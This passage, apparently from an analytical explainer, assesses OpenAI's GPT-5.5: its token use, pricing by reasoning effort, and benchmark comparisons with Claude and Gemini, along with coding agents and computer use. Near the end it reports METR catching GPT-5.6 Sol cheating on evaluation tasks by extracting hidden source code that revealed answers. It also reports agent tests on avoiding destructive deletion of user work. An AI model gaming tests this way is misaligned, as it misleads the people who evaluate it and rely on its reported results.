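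That can't be the whole explanation. For prompts of 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, the median answer was 52% longer and every price had doubled, so the cost per token should have more than doubled. It rose by only 69%. A change in caching between the two periods could well explain the difference. GPT-5.4 requests with more than 50,000 tokens of input cost less than 75 cents per million tokens on average, under a third of the normal input price, so most of that input must have come from the cache. A modest change in how often customers reused text would have changed these figures considerably. The medians also don't show how long the longest answers were, and those answers could account for much of the spending.

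The comparison has other weaknesses. The first period was a Tuesday to Thursday and the second included a weekend, so the same customers may have been doing different work. The study also measured cost per token rather than per finished job. If GPT-5.5 needed six requests for a job that had taken GPT-5.4 ten, the customer's savings would not show up in these figures.

Still, when prices double and answers are only 100 or 200 tokens long, using fewer tokens can't save much. OpenAI's claim was also narrower than many readers thought. It wrote that GPT-5.5 used significantly fewer tokens on the same Codex tasks, and that it had tuned Codex to give most users better results with fewer tokens. Coding agents reason at length, so they have many tokens to cut. The index results support the claim for that kind of work. The OpenRouter figures are decent evidence that it doesn't extend to short, routine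 requests, which make up much of what developers buy.

Codex subscribers pay a monthly fee instead of a price per token, so the saving mainly lets them do more work before reaching their usage limits.

Using fewer tokens is only good if the work is still complete. Kan and colleagues, who tested GPT-5.5 before its release at the research firm SemiAnalysis, quote engineers who liked how much context it gathered before changing code. Another engineer found it too conservative about making changes, which saved tokens but made the result less correct. The team began rechecking the work when its output included the words "narrow fix". GPT-5.5 scored higher than GPT-5.4 on the index while using fewer tokens, so on graded tasks the savings did not generally come from doing less. But an automatic test checks only what its author specified, which may be less than a reviewer wants.

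### Choosing a reasoning effort

Adjusting the reasoning effort could change a customer's bill far more than choosing between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Artificial Analysis published the cost of running its index at several reasoning settings. The scores for the high, low and non-reasoning settings come from Design for Online's pages *GPT-5.5 (high)*, *GPT-5.5 (low)* and *GPT-5.5 (Non-reasoning)*, which reproduce Artificial Analysis's data.

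| Model and effort | Index score | Cost to run the index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 60 | About $3,400 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 59 | No figure |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 57 | About $1,200 |
| GPT-5.5, low | 51 | About $500 |
| GPT-5.5, non-reasoning | 41 | No figure |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 57 | About $2,800 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, max | 57 | About $4,800 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, non-reasoning, high | About 51 | About $1,000 |
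| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 | About $900 |

Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-5.5 at xhigh cost 30% less than Opus 4.7 at max and 20% more than GPT-5.4. Those percentages imply costs of about $3,400 for GPT-5.5 and about $2,800 for GPT-5.4.

Raising the reasoning effort from low to medium adds six points for about $700, or a little over $110 a point. Going from medium to xhigh adds three points for about $2,200, or more than $700 a point. The setting that took first place on the index was therefore expensive to run, and few customers would need it. Medium is the default in OpenAI's API.

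On this set of tests, GPT-5.5 cost more than GPT-5.4 at the same effort setting, but at medium effort it matched the score of GPT-5.4 at xhigh for about 43% of the cost.

Kan and colleagues argue that buyers should go by cost per task. Opus 4.7 is a good example of why, since its output price is lower but its bill is much larger.

### How OpenAI kept the speed up

OpenAI says that to match GPT-5.4's time per token, it redesigned inference (running a finished model for customers) as a single system of hardware and software.

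It describes only one improvement in detail, the load-balancing rules that Codex wrote. The old method split requests into a fixed number of chunks, which could leave some cores with too much work while others sat idle. Splitting a small request into too many chunks also wastes time, since each chunk takes time to set up and combine. The new rules increased generation speed by over 20%, so each token takes about a sixth less time.

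OpenAI's engineers also used Codex to sketch ideas, set up experiments and help choose which optimizations to work on further, and GPT-5.5 helped find and write some of the improvements. OpenAI has not said how much of the final speed came from this work and how much from newer chips.

GPT-5.5 takes the same time per token as GPT-5.4 and uses 40% fewer tokens at xhigh, so it should spend about 40% less time generating an answer. In June, Artificial Analysis measured an average of 3.7 minutes per index task for GPT-5.5, 6.4 for Claude Opus 4.8, the successor to Opus 4.7, and 1.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Reasoning effort also has a large effect on the wait before the first word of the answer, which is about 29 seconds at xhigh, 7 at medium and 3 at low, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.5*.

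Generating more tokens per second on the same chips should also lower OpenAI's costs, but OpenAI raised the price. It justified the increase by citing the model's intelligence and token efficiency, and didn't mention the cost of serving it.

### What the same performance cost later in 2026

In June, Artificial Analysis began publishing an average cost per task, which includes the discount for cached input. The table shows results on version 4.1 of its index, where GPT-5.5 scored 55.

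| Reported in 2026 | Model and effort | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | GPT-5.5, xhigh | 55 | $0.99 |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8, max | 56 | $1.78 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Terra, max | 55 | $0.55 |
| July | Grok 4.5, high | 54 | $0.31 |
| September | GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 59 | $0.63 |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3, xhigh | 61 | $0.55 |

OpenAI's own Terra launched at $2.50 for input and $15 for output, the same price as GPT-5.4, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026). Eleven weeks after GPT-5.5's release, OpenAI's customers could therefore get the same index score at GPT-5.4's price per token. A week later, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) noted that Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, scored within a point of GPT-5.5 for less than a third of the cost per task.

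By September, customers could buy a better model than GPT-5.5 for less. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cost $0.55 per task and that no model scoring 59 or more was cheaper. Customers willing to accept slightly worse performance than GPT-5.5's could save much more. DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, a Chinese model, scored 50 points at about $0.03 per task, according to a chart reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison.

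OpenAI responded by cutting prices on its newer models. By August, it had reduced Terra to $2 and $12, and Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model, from $1 and $6 to $0.20 and $1.20. It then lowered Sol, the largest, to $4 and $20. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) said this promotion would last until at least November 21. GPT-5.5 still costs $5 and $30. Artificial Analysis now marks it as deprecated and gives the median prices in its class as $2 and $10.

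Dollar figures from the autumn cannot be compared with those in the table because Artificial Analysis changed its tests again. In October, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.5 (Xhigh)* listed a score of 38 and a cost of $2.63 per task for the model, although its price per token had not changed.

The best performance became more expensive. On OpenAI's September price list, GPT-6 Astra costs $10 for input and $50 for output, while the smaller GPT-6 Sol costs $2 and $10. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the larger model costs $6.24 per task on the revised index at max effort and $1.42 at low effort.

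## How did OpenAI's own benchmarks compare it with Claude and Gemini?

OpenAI's launch announcement has 20 rows of benchmark results with scores for both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.5 scored higher on 12 of them. It scored higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on 11 of 16 rows. A shorter chart at the top of the announcement makes the comparison with Opus look more one-sided, because GPT-5.5 scored higher on all seven rows that had scores for both.

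### The full table

OpenAI put its complete results in a 37-row table near the end of the announcement. Some benchmarks take up several rows because OpenAI ran them at different difficulty levels or text lengths, or with and without tools. GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 on 33 rows, tied on one and did slightly worse on three. Many rows have no figures for rival companies' models, and two use the older Opus 4.6. The count of 12 to 8 excludes those two rows.

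| Kind of test | GPT-5.5 ahead of Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 ahead of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (82.7% to 69.4%) | SWE-Bench Pro (64.3% to 58.6%) |
| Office work | GDPval (84.9% to 80.3%), OfficeQA Pro (54.1% to 43.6%) | FinanceAgent (64.4% to 60.0%) |
| Computer and tool use | BrowseComp (84.4% to 79.3%), OSWorld-Verified | MCP Atlas (79.1% to 75.3%) |
| Mathematics and academic questions | FrontierMath, two rows | Humanity's Last Exam, two rows; GPQA Diamond |
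| Long texts | MRCR, two rows | Graphwalks, two rows |
| Abstract puzzles | ARC-AGI-1 (95.0% to 93.5%), ARC-AGI-2 (85.0% to 75.8%) | None |
| Cybersecurity | CyberGym | None |

GPT-5.5's wins were also larger. Its median lead was about 9 percentage points, while Opus's was under 4, and Opus never led by more than 5.7. This comparison is rough, because a point on one test isn't equivalent to a point on another. Each model won at least one test in five of the seven categories, including coding and office work.

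Gemini beat GPT-5.5 on BrowseComp, MCP Atlas, GPQA Diamond, ARC-AGI-1 and the no-tools version of Humanity's Last Exam. Gemini did worst on OfficeQA Pro, a test of document reasoning from the software company Databricks, where it scored 18.1%.

### What the tests ask for

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, such as cracking a password-protected file or building a Linux kernel, that a model must complete by typing commands. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task comes with written instructions, an isolated computing environment, a reference solution and a set of automatic tests. The score is the share of tasks whose tests pass. GPT-5.5's lead over Opus is about 12 tasks.

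MCP Atlas also tests tool use, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to outside services. The benchmark's 36 servers offer services including databases and market data. The three companies' models had close scores, and GPT-5.5's was the lowest.

BrowseComp consists of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. In one example, the model has to identify the teams in a soccer match from the referee's nationality and the number of yellow cards and substitutions. GPT-5.5 scored 84.4%, slightly below Gemini's 85.9%, while GPT-5.5 Pro had the best score in the table at 90.1%. Some of the answers have leaked online. When Anthropic ran Claude Mythos Preview on BrowseComp without tools or reasoning, the model still answered 24% of the questions correctly, sometimes by deduction but probably sometimes from memory.

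In FinanceAgent, the model analyzes companies' recent filings with the US financial regulator. Human experts wrote the tasks. According to Kan and colleagues, OpenAI's older model GPT-4o drafted the grading criteria, people reviewed them, and a language model grades the answers.

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-level questions, of which about four-fifths require an exact short answer and the rest are multiple choice. Without tools, GPT-5.5 scored 41.4%, behind Opus (46.9%) and Gemini (44.4%). With web search and other tools, it scored 52.2%, ahead of Gemini but behind Opus (54.7%). Kan and his coauthors cite a study in which about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in the benchmark's answer key contradicted published research.

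ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles. The model sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. GPT-5.5 scored 85.0%, compared with 77.1% for Gemini and 73.3% for GPT-5.4. On the older and easier ARC-AGI-1, Gemini led with 98.0%.

GPT-5.5's largest leads were on one of the two long-text tests, the retrieval test MRCR. On the longest texts, where GPT-5.4's score had fallen to 36.6%, GPT-5.5 scored 74.0% and Opus 4.7 scored 32.2%. Between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 led Opus by 87.5% to 59.2%.

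Graphwalks is harder to do by retrieval alone. It fills the context window with a network of points that have meaningless names, and the model has to follow the links between them. In one version it lists the points a certain number of steps from a starting point, and in the other it lists the points that link to the starting point. If *P* is the share of listed points that are correct and *R* is the share of correct points that the model listed, the score is

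2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

A model therefore can't score well by listing everything, or by listing only the one point it is sure of. At 256,000 tokens, Opus 4.7 led GPT-5.5 by about three percentage points on both versions. At a million tokens, OpenAI had figures only for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 beat it on one version, 45.4% to 41.2%, and lost to it on the other, 58.5% to 72.0%.

GPT-5.5 was much better than Opus at finding passages in a very long text, but it had no clear advantage at tracing connections through one. Opus's small leads on Graphwalks are doubtful because Anthropic's scoring for its Claude models gives full marks for an empty answer when the correct list is empty, while the published formula gives zero.

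### The chart at the top

The short chart has nine rows, seven of which include a score for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 won all seven. The full table adds 13 rows with scores for both models, of which Opus 4.7 won eight and GPT-5.5 won five. A random selection of seven of these 20 rows would contain only GPT-5.5 wins about 1% of the time.

Some selection is normal in a product announcement, and most of the chart's nine rows test agentic work, which OpenAI was selling the model for. But the chart left out SWE-Bench Pro, MCP Atlas and FinanceAgent, which also test agentic work. It did include one loss to Gemini, on BrowseComp, with GPT-5.5 Pro's winning score in the same row.

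Kan and colleagues accused OpenAI of "sneaky benchmark reporting", over SWE-Bench Pro in particular. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, published in February, had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for the most popular coding benchmark. OpenAI had audited the problems that models often failed on the older benchmark and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests. Two months later, the launch chart left out SWE-Bench Pro but included Expert-SWE, an internal OpenAI test with no scores for rivals. Kan and colleagues thought OpenAI had obviously left out SWE-Bench Pro because Opus had won on it.

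The criticism is mostly fair. OpenAI did give GPT-5.5's score in the main text of the announcement, where it said the model solved more tasks in a single pass than "previous models." But it showed only in the full table, further down, that a competitor's current model had solved even more.

Kan and his coauthors suspect that OpenAI left Anthropic's models out of the GPT-5.4 announcement because GPT-5.4 would have lost badly to Opus 4.6. The published scores don't support this. In a table Anthropic published in April, GPT-5.4 leads Opus 4.6 on five of the eight rows that have scores for both models, including SWE-Bench Pro (57.7% to 53.4%).

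### Did Opus remember the answers?

SWE-Bench Pro comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests. Each task is based on a real change to a software project. The model gets the code from before the change and a description of what to do. It succeeds if its code passes new tests that it can't see and doesn't break anything that already worked. The public set has 731 tasks, of which Opus solved about 470 and GPT-5.5 about 428.

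According to The Decoder, OpenAI noted in a footnote to this row that Anthropic had acknowledged signs of memorization on some of the tasks.

Anthropic had indeed written that its screens flagged a subset of the problems, and that Opus 4.7 still improved on Opus 4.6 when those problems were excluded. That doesn't show how Opus 4.7 compares with GPT-5.5. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, a short critique from the time, criticizes Anthropic for publishing neither the flagged problems nor the score without them. It also notes that OpenAI never disclosed whether GPT-5.5 showed the same signs.

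By a rough calculation, memorization could account for Opus 4.7's whole lead on SWE-Bench Pro only in close to the worst case, and only if GPT-5.5 had gained nothing from memorization. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a memorization screen that removed 8% to 15% of the problems in each benchmark. If a screen flagged 15% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks for Opus, and Opus had solved all of them, its score on the rest would be (64.3 − 15) / 85, or 58.0%, roughly level with GPT-5.5's 58.6%. With 8% flagged and all of them solved, Opus would still have 61.2%.

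OpenAI's earlier research also weakens its footnote. According to *How good is Mythos?*, a statistical comparison of Mythos Preview with public models, OpenAI checked SWE-Bench Pro for contamination in February. It found fewer and milder cases than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete reference solution word for word. Anthropic's screening of Mythos Preview found the opposite, with a median estimated probability of memorization of 42% on SWE-Bench Pro and 35% on Verified. Either more of SWE-Bench Pro had leaked than OpenAI thought, or the AI judge that produced Anthropic's estimates isn't very accurate.

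Later in 2026, OpenAI found a bigger problem in a new audit, described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one and a researcher made the final decision, confirming 200 as broken. Human software engineers, five to a task, counted 249 broken tasks. In one case, the instructions specified a single space at the start of a line but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail. Other tests were so loose that incomplete work could pass.

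OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and stopped recommending it. That is roughly 220 tasks, five times the 42 that separated Opus from GPT-5.5. Both models faced the same faults, so the result is still weak evidence in Opus's favor, but it is weaker than either side treated it as being in April.

The tasks are also small, requiring an average of 120 added lines of code, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*. That criticism came from Datacurve, which makes a competing test on which GPT-5.5 came first.

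### The lead on Terminal-Bench

GPT-5.5's 13-point lead over Opus 4.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 is hard to interpret because OpenAI and Anthropic ran the test differently. Anthropic used Terminus-2, the plain harness that comes with the benchmark, and switched off Opus 4.7's thinking. OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 at xhigh reasoning effort. According to Anthropic, OpenAI used a specialized harness for GPT-5.4's published score, and it probably did the same for GPT-5.5.

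Terminal-Bench scores depend on the setup. OpenAI reported 75.1% for GPT-5.4, while Anthropic measured 68.3% for the same model with the command-line version of Codex. In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 21 of 36 Terminal-Bench tasks (58%) with an unmodified Terminus-2. The margin of error for a sample of 36 is about 16 points, but even the top of that range is well below OpenAI's 82.7%. Reasoning effort may explain part of the gap, and so may server speed, since the tasks have fixed time limits and a slower model gets fewer steps.

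Kan and colleagues argue that testing models in different harnesses is not a flaw, because customers use Codex or Claude Code and never the bare model. This is a good argument for testing each model in its own company's product, but it doesn't justify the comparison in this row, which ran Opus 4.7 in Terminus-2 with thinking off. Claude Code customers weren't using that setup. GPT-5.5 may well have been better at terminal work, but the 13-point gap probably overstates its lead.

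In the same table, OpenAI left out other companies' results for Tau2-bench Telecom because those companies had adjusted the prompts and OpenAI had not. Applying the same rule to the Terminal-Bench row would have removed Opus 4.7.

### How far to trust the other rows

OpenAI ran its GPT models at xhigh effort in a research environment, and says the output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's. The API defaults to medium effort, a lower setting than the one used for the table. The table gives no margins of error, so a reader can't tell whether a small lead, such as the 0.7 points on OSWorld-Verified, reflects a real difference.

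Many of the Claude and Gemini scores seem to be the ones Anthropic and Google published themselves. Five of the Gemini scores are identical to figures that Anthropic had already collected from other developers' publications. Each company tries hardest to get good results from its own model, so copying its figures is fairer than running its model carelessly. But it also means that each company's scores in a row come from a different test setup.

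MCP Atlas is less open to this objection because OpenAI attributes the results to Scale AI. GPT-5.5 came third there, behind Opus and Gemini.

Independent checks support OpenAI's own scores. Artificial Analysis measured 93.5% for GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond, and OpenAI reported 93.6%. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reproduced OpenAI's GPT-5.4 result on that benchmark using Codex. OpenAI's numbers look like honest measurements of its models in its own setup, but the gaps between companies' scores are much less certain.

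### Two versions of GDPval

On OpenAI's GDPval, Opus 4.7 scored 80.3%, below even GPT-5.4's 83.0%. But on GDPval-AA, the version in the Artificial Analysis index, Opus led GPT-5.4 by 79 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 61% of their head-to-head comparisons.

OpenAI and Artificial Analysis both use OpenAI's office tasks, but they grade the work differently. OpenAI pays experts in each occupation to judge it, whereas Artificial Analysis used a language model. OpenAI also built an automatic grader, but Kan and colleagues say the company still relies on human graders for its official results because it found them more reliable.

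OpenAI's version of GDPval compares each model's work with a human professional's, while GDPval-AA compares models with each other. Two models can each match or beat the professional on four tasks out of five even if one of them regularly beats the other. Once both score above 80%, the human comparison leaves little room to distinguish them.

OpenAI also counts a tie as a full success, while Elo counts it as half. In a hypothetical set of 100 tasks, suppose one model beats the professional on 50, ties on 33 and loses 17, while another wins 70, ties on 10 and loses 20. The first model leads by 83% to 80% under OpenAI's method, but the second leads by 75% to 66.5% if ties count as half. The launch table doesn't separate wins from ties, but OpenAI's rule would put a model that often produces outstanding work and sometimes fails at a disadvantage.

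The 2.7-point gap on OpenAI's version was too small to rank the models with much confidence. If the company used the same 220 tasks as Artificial Analysis, the gap is about six tasks. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 2.6 points lower than standard GPT-5.5, even though it uses more computation.

GDPval-AA is more useful for choosing between two models because it compares them directly, provided the reader trusts an AI judge. OpenAI's version is better for judging whether a model's work is comparable to a professional's. Both tests give the model a clear, complete assignment and one attempt, which is easier than most office work.

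### Beside Claude Mythos Preview

The next table adds the scores that Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model that OpenAI left out of its comparison.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 58.6% | 64.3% | 77.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 82.7% | 69.4% | 82% |
| BrowseComp | 84.4% | 79.3% | 86.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 41.4% | 46.9% | 56.8% |
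| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 52.2% | 54.7% | 64.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 93.6% | 94.2% | 94.5% |

Mythos Preview was far ahead of GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam. The two models were level on Terminal-Bench, where the 0.7-point difference between them is less than one task. Anthropic suspected that time limits and unclear tasks were lowering Mythos Preview's score. With corrected tasks and a four-hour limit, Mythos Preview scored 92.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 75.3%. Anthropic's card predates GPT-5.5, so it has no matching figure for that model.

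Mythos Preview's 77.8% on SWE-Bench Pro looks odd after OpenAI's audit. If 30% of the 731 tasks are broken, only about 512 are sound. Mythos Preview passed about 569, so it would have passed more than 50 broken ones. Loose tests could explain many of those passes, and memorization could explain others.

There is a good case for leaving a restricted model out of a launch table, since customers couldn't buy it. *How good is Mythos?* adds that a few companies very often get a model weeks before the public does, and that OpenAI published striking results for its o3 model months before releasing it. Comparing one company's unreleased model with another's released one favors whichever company announces earliest.

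But OpenAI also called GPT-5.5's Terminal-Bench score "state-of-the-art", which is a claim about the best result anyone has achieved. Anthropic had openly conceded that Opus 4.7 trailed Mythos when it released the model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported. A buyer in April could reasonably ignore Mythos Preview, but anyone trying to judge how capable AI had become needed to consider it. *How good is Mythos?* puts the model only one or two months ahead of the general trend, mainly because of SWE-Bench Pro.

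### The same benchmarks in late 2026

Frontier labs have stopped using most of these tests. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then withdrew its support for the benchmark. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* includes only one of the tests, Humanity's Last Exam, in its results table in the same form OpenAI used in April. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 74.2% on it with tools, and GPT-6 Astra scores 57.2%, five points more than GPT-5.5.

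Terminal-Bench is now at version 4.0, and reporting of its results has improved. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* gives a standard error of 2.6 points for that model's score. It also compares Anthropic's own result for the earlier Opus 5 (52.3%) with the one on the public leaderboard (51.8%).

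## How well did it write software and operate a computer?

GPT-5.5 scored about one to eight points higher than GPT-5.4 on the three coding tests in OpenAI's launch table and on its main test of computer use. Engineers at the research firm SemiAnalysis, who had done nearly all their coding in Anthropic's Claude Code, moved part of that work to Codex after trying GPT-5.5. They found it better than Claude at hard, well-defined problems such as finding bugs, but worse at working out what someone wanted from a short request.

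### The end of the separate Codex models

OpenAI merged its coding models into its main line with GPT-5.4. Romain Huet, OpenAI's head of developer experience, confirmed this in April, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. Some coverage linked the merger to GPT-5.5 instead, possibly because Huet was explaining why there would be no GPT-5.5-Codex. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its dedicated coding model Codex again, folding it into GPT-5.5* makes this link in its headline, but its text names GPT-5.4.

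OpenAI's early Codex models were variants of its general models. OpenAI described GPT-5-Codex as a version of GPT-5 "further optimized for agentic coding", and its *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) described that model as a similarly optimized version of GPT-5.2. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was broader. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), it combined GPT-5.2-Codex's coding ability with GPT-5.2's reasoning and professional knowledge, and ran 25% faster.

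OpenAI said it chose the name GPT-5.4 partly "to simplify the choice between models when using Codex." Judging by the company's scores, another reason may be that the coding model was no longer very specialized.

| Test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 62.2% | 77.3% | 75.1% | 82.7% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 55.6% | 56.8% | 57.7% | 58.6% |
| GDPval | 70.9% | 70.9% | 83.0% | 84.9% |
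| Investment-banking models (internal) | 68.4% | 79.3% | 87.3% | 88.5% |
| FinanceAgent | 59.5% | 54.0% | 56.0% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.3-Codex matched GPT-5.2 on GDPval, a test of office tasks, and beat it by 11 points at building the spreadsheet models a junior banker might make, but trailed it on FinanceAgent. These results gave OpenAI little reason to keep making customers choose between two models.

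The merger did reduce performance on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where GPT-5.4 scored two points lower than GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-5.5 left out GPT-5.3-Codex, so it showed a gain of 7.6 points over GPT-5.4 on that test. The gain over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's best earlier model on the test, was 5.4 points.

One model with Codex in its name, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, stayed on sale. OpenAI distilled it from GPT-5.3, meaning that it trained this smaller model to imitate the larger one. Kan and colleagues write that Spark runs on Cerebras chips and is faster but less capable.

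### How a coding agent works

Suppose a programmer tells Codex that a booking form rejects valid dates. The harness sends the model this request, along with standing instructions and a list of tools. The model can't open files itself, so it writes a command, such as a search for the code that handles dates, and the harness runs the command and returns the result. After reading a few files, the model plans and writes a change, which the harness applies. The model then has the harness run the project's tests. If one fails, the harness returns the error message, and the model revises its change and tries again. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of another command.

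An agent reads far more than it writes because the harness resends the conversation at every step. In preliminary data from Kan and colleagues, input tokens outnumbered output tokens by about 80 to 1 in Codex and 100 to 1 in Claude Code. They think Codex probably costs less per task than Claude Code because it takes in less text overall.

A long session can also fill the context window. OpenAI credited some of GPT-5.2-Codex's improvement on long tasks to context compaction, which replaces the earlier conversation with a shorter version. Tool descriptions also take up room, sometimes tens of thousands of tokens. OpenAI introduced tool search with GPT-5.4, which gives the model a brief list of tools and lets it look up a tool's full description only when it needs it. Like compaction, tool search saves tokens through the harness as much as through the model, and on 250 tasks from MCP Atlas it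 cut total token use by 47% with no loss of accuracy.

### Tests of long programming tasks

Expert-SWE is OpenAI's internal test of long coding tasks. OpenAI estimates that a person would need a median of 20 hours to finish one. GPT-5.5 completed 73.1% of the tasks, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, so it failed about one-seventh less often. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 also used fewer tokens than GPT-5.4.

Nobody outside OpenAI can check this result. The launch announcement doesn't give the number of tasks or the grading method, and the company ran no competing models on the test. The result is reasonable evidence that GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.4 at long jobs, since both faced the same tasks. But it doesn't show that GPT-5.5 can do three-quarters of what a programmer does in half a week, because someone had already chosen each task and made it possible to grade, which is often a good part of the work.

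METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models work on their own, has a public measure of the same kind of ability. It gives a model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most of them it has paid skilled people to do the same task against the clock. It then fits a curve to the model's results. If *t* is the time a person needs, the probability that the model succeeds is roughly

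1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *β* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The value *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the model works, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, whose last listed update is from May 8, lists GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon. METR added one for GPT-5.4 in April, but it says it has limited capacity and skips some releases. A time horizon for GPT-5.5 might not have been very informative anyway, because METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

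METR had a different problem when it tried to measure the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same simple harness (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the attempts where the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
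|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't treat any of these as a robust measurement, but they are a reason for caution about Expert-SWE. Completing 73% of tasks with a median length of 20 hours would suggest a time horizon well above 20 hours, yet METR's standard method gave about 11 hours for a stronger model. Both results could be right, since the interval is wide and the two sets of tasks differ. But the published score doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 found any shortcuts on Expert-SWE.

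OpenAI also cited an outside measure, Artificial Analysis's Coding Index, to claim that GPT-5.5 delivered "state-of-the-art intelligence at half the cost of competitive frontier coding models." At the time, the index combined Terminal-Bench Hard and SciCode. The weights estimated earlier give GPT-5.5 a score of about 59.

OpenAI's claim about cost holds up against Opus 4.7 but probably not against Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Running the full Intelligence Index cost less with GPT-5.5 than with Opus, but more than with Gemini, even when GPT-5.5 was set to medium effort. Those totals cover all ten tests, so the costs for coding alone could differ. OpenAI also didn't specify which competitors or settings it meant.

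### Operating a computer

Much office software was built for people with a screen and a mouse and has no API an agent could use. Computer use lets a model operate this software through the screen instead. The harness sends the model a screenshot, and the model replies with an action, such as a click at certain coordinates or some text to type. The harness carries out the action and sends a new screenshot, and the model checks whether the action worked before choosing the next one.

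GPT-5.4 was the first general-purpose OpenAI model with a built-in ability to operate a computer. It can also write code that controls a browser through a library such as Playwright, so it doesn't have to find every button visually.

OSWorld-Verified tests computer use in ordinary desktop programs, including the office suite LibreOffice, the image editor GIMP and the media player VLC. According to Kan and colleagues, nine computer science students wrote the tasks by hand, and each task has a script that checks whether the computer ends up in the right state. GPT-5.5 scored 78.7%, compared with 75.0% for GPT-5.4 and 78.0% for Opus 4.7. OpenAI reports a human score of 72.4%.

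The 0.7-point lead over Opus is too small to mean much, particularly on a test where the setup affects scores so much. OpenAI raised its reported score for GPT-5.3-Codex from 64.7% to 74.0% after rerunning the model with a new option that kept screenshots at their original resolution. Unless the two companies used nearly identical settings, a difference of less than one point doesn't show which model is better.

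The gain over GPT-5.4 is more believable, since OpenAI tested both models. GPT-5.5 may be better at planning its actions or detecting when one has failed, which would fit OpenAI's description of a model that checks its work and keeps going. Better image understanding probably doesn't explain the gain, because the two models tied at 81.2% without tools on MMMU Pro, which tests that ability.

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 both now score above people on OSWorld-Verified, but they still fail more than one task in five, and an employer would not be happy with an assistant who did that. If the failures are independent, GPT-5.5, with its 78.7% success rate, would complete five tasks in a row only 30% of the time, compared with 24% for GPT-5.4.

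Models can do much better on narrow, repetitive work. One customer quoted by OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 on about 30,000 property tax and homeowners' association websites. The model succeeded 95% of the time on the first attempt and 100% of the time within three attempts, while earlier models had succeeded 73% to 79% of the time. A company that fills in thousands of similar forms can also build its own checks to reduce the harm from failed attempts.

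### Destructive mistakes and asking first

An agent that can edit files can also delete the wrong ones, and the danger is greatest when a user asks it to clean up or undo its work in a folder the user has also been changing. OpenAI trained its agents to revert their own changes after long sessions while leaving simulated user work alone, and its system card reports how well they learned to do this. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

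| Test | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids destructive actions | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Reverts its own changes perfectly | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| Preserves the user's work | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
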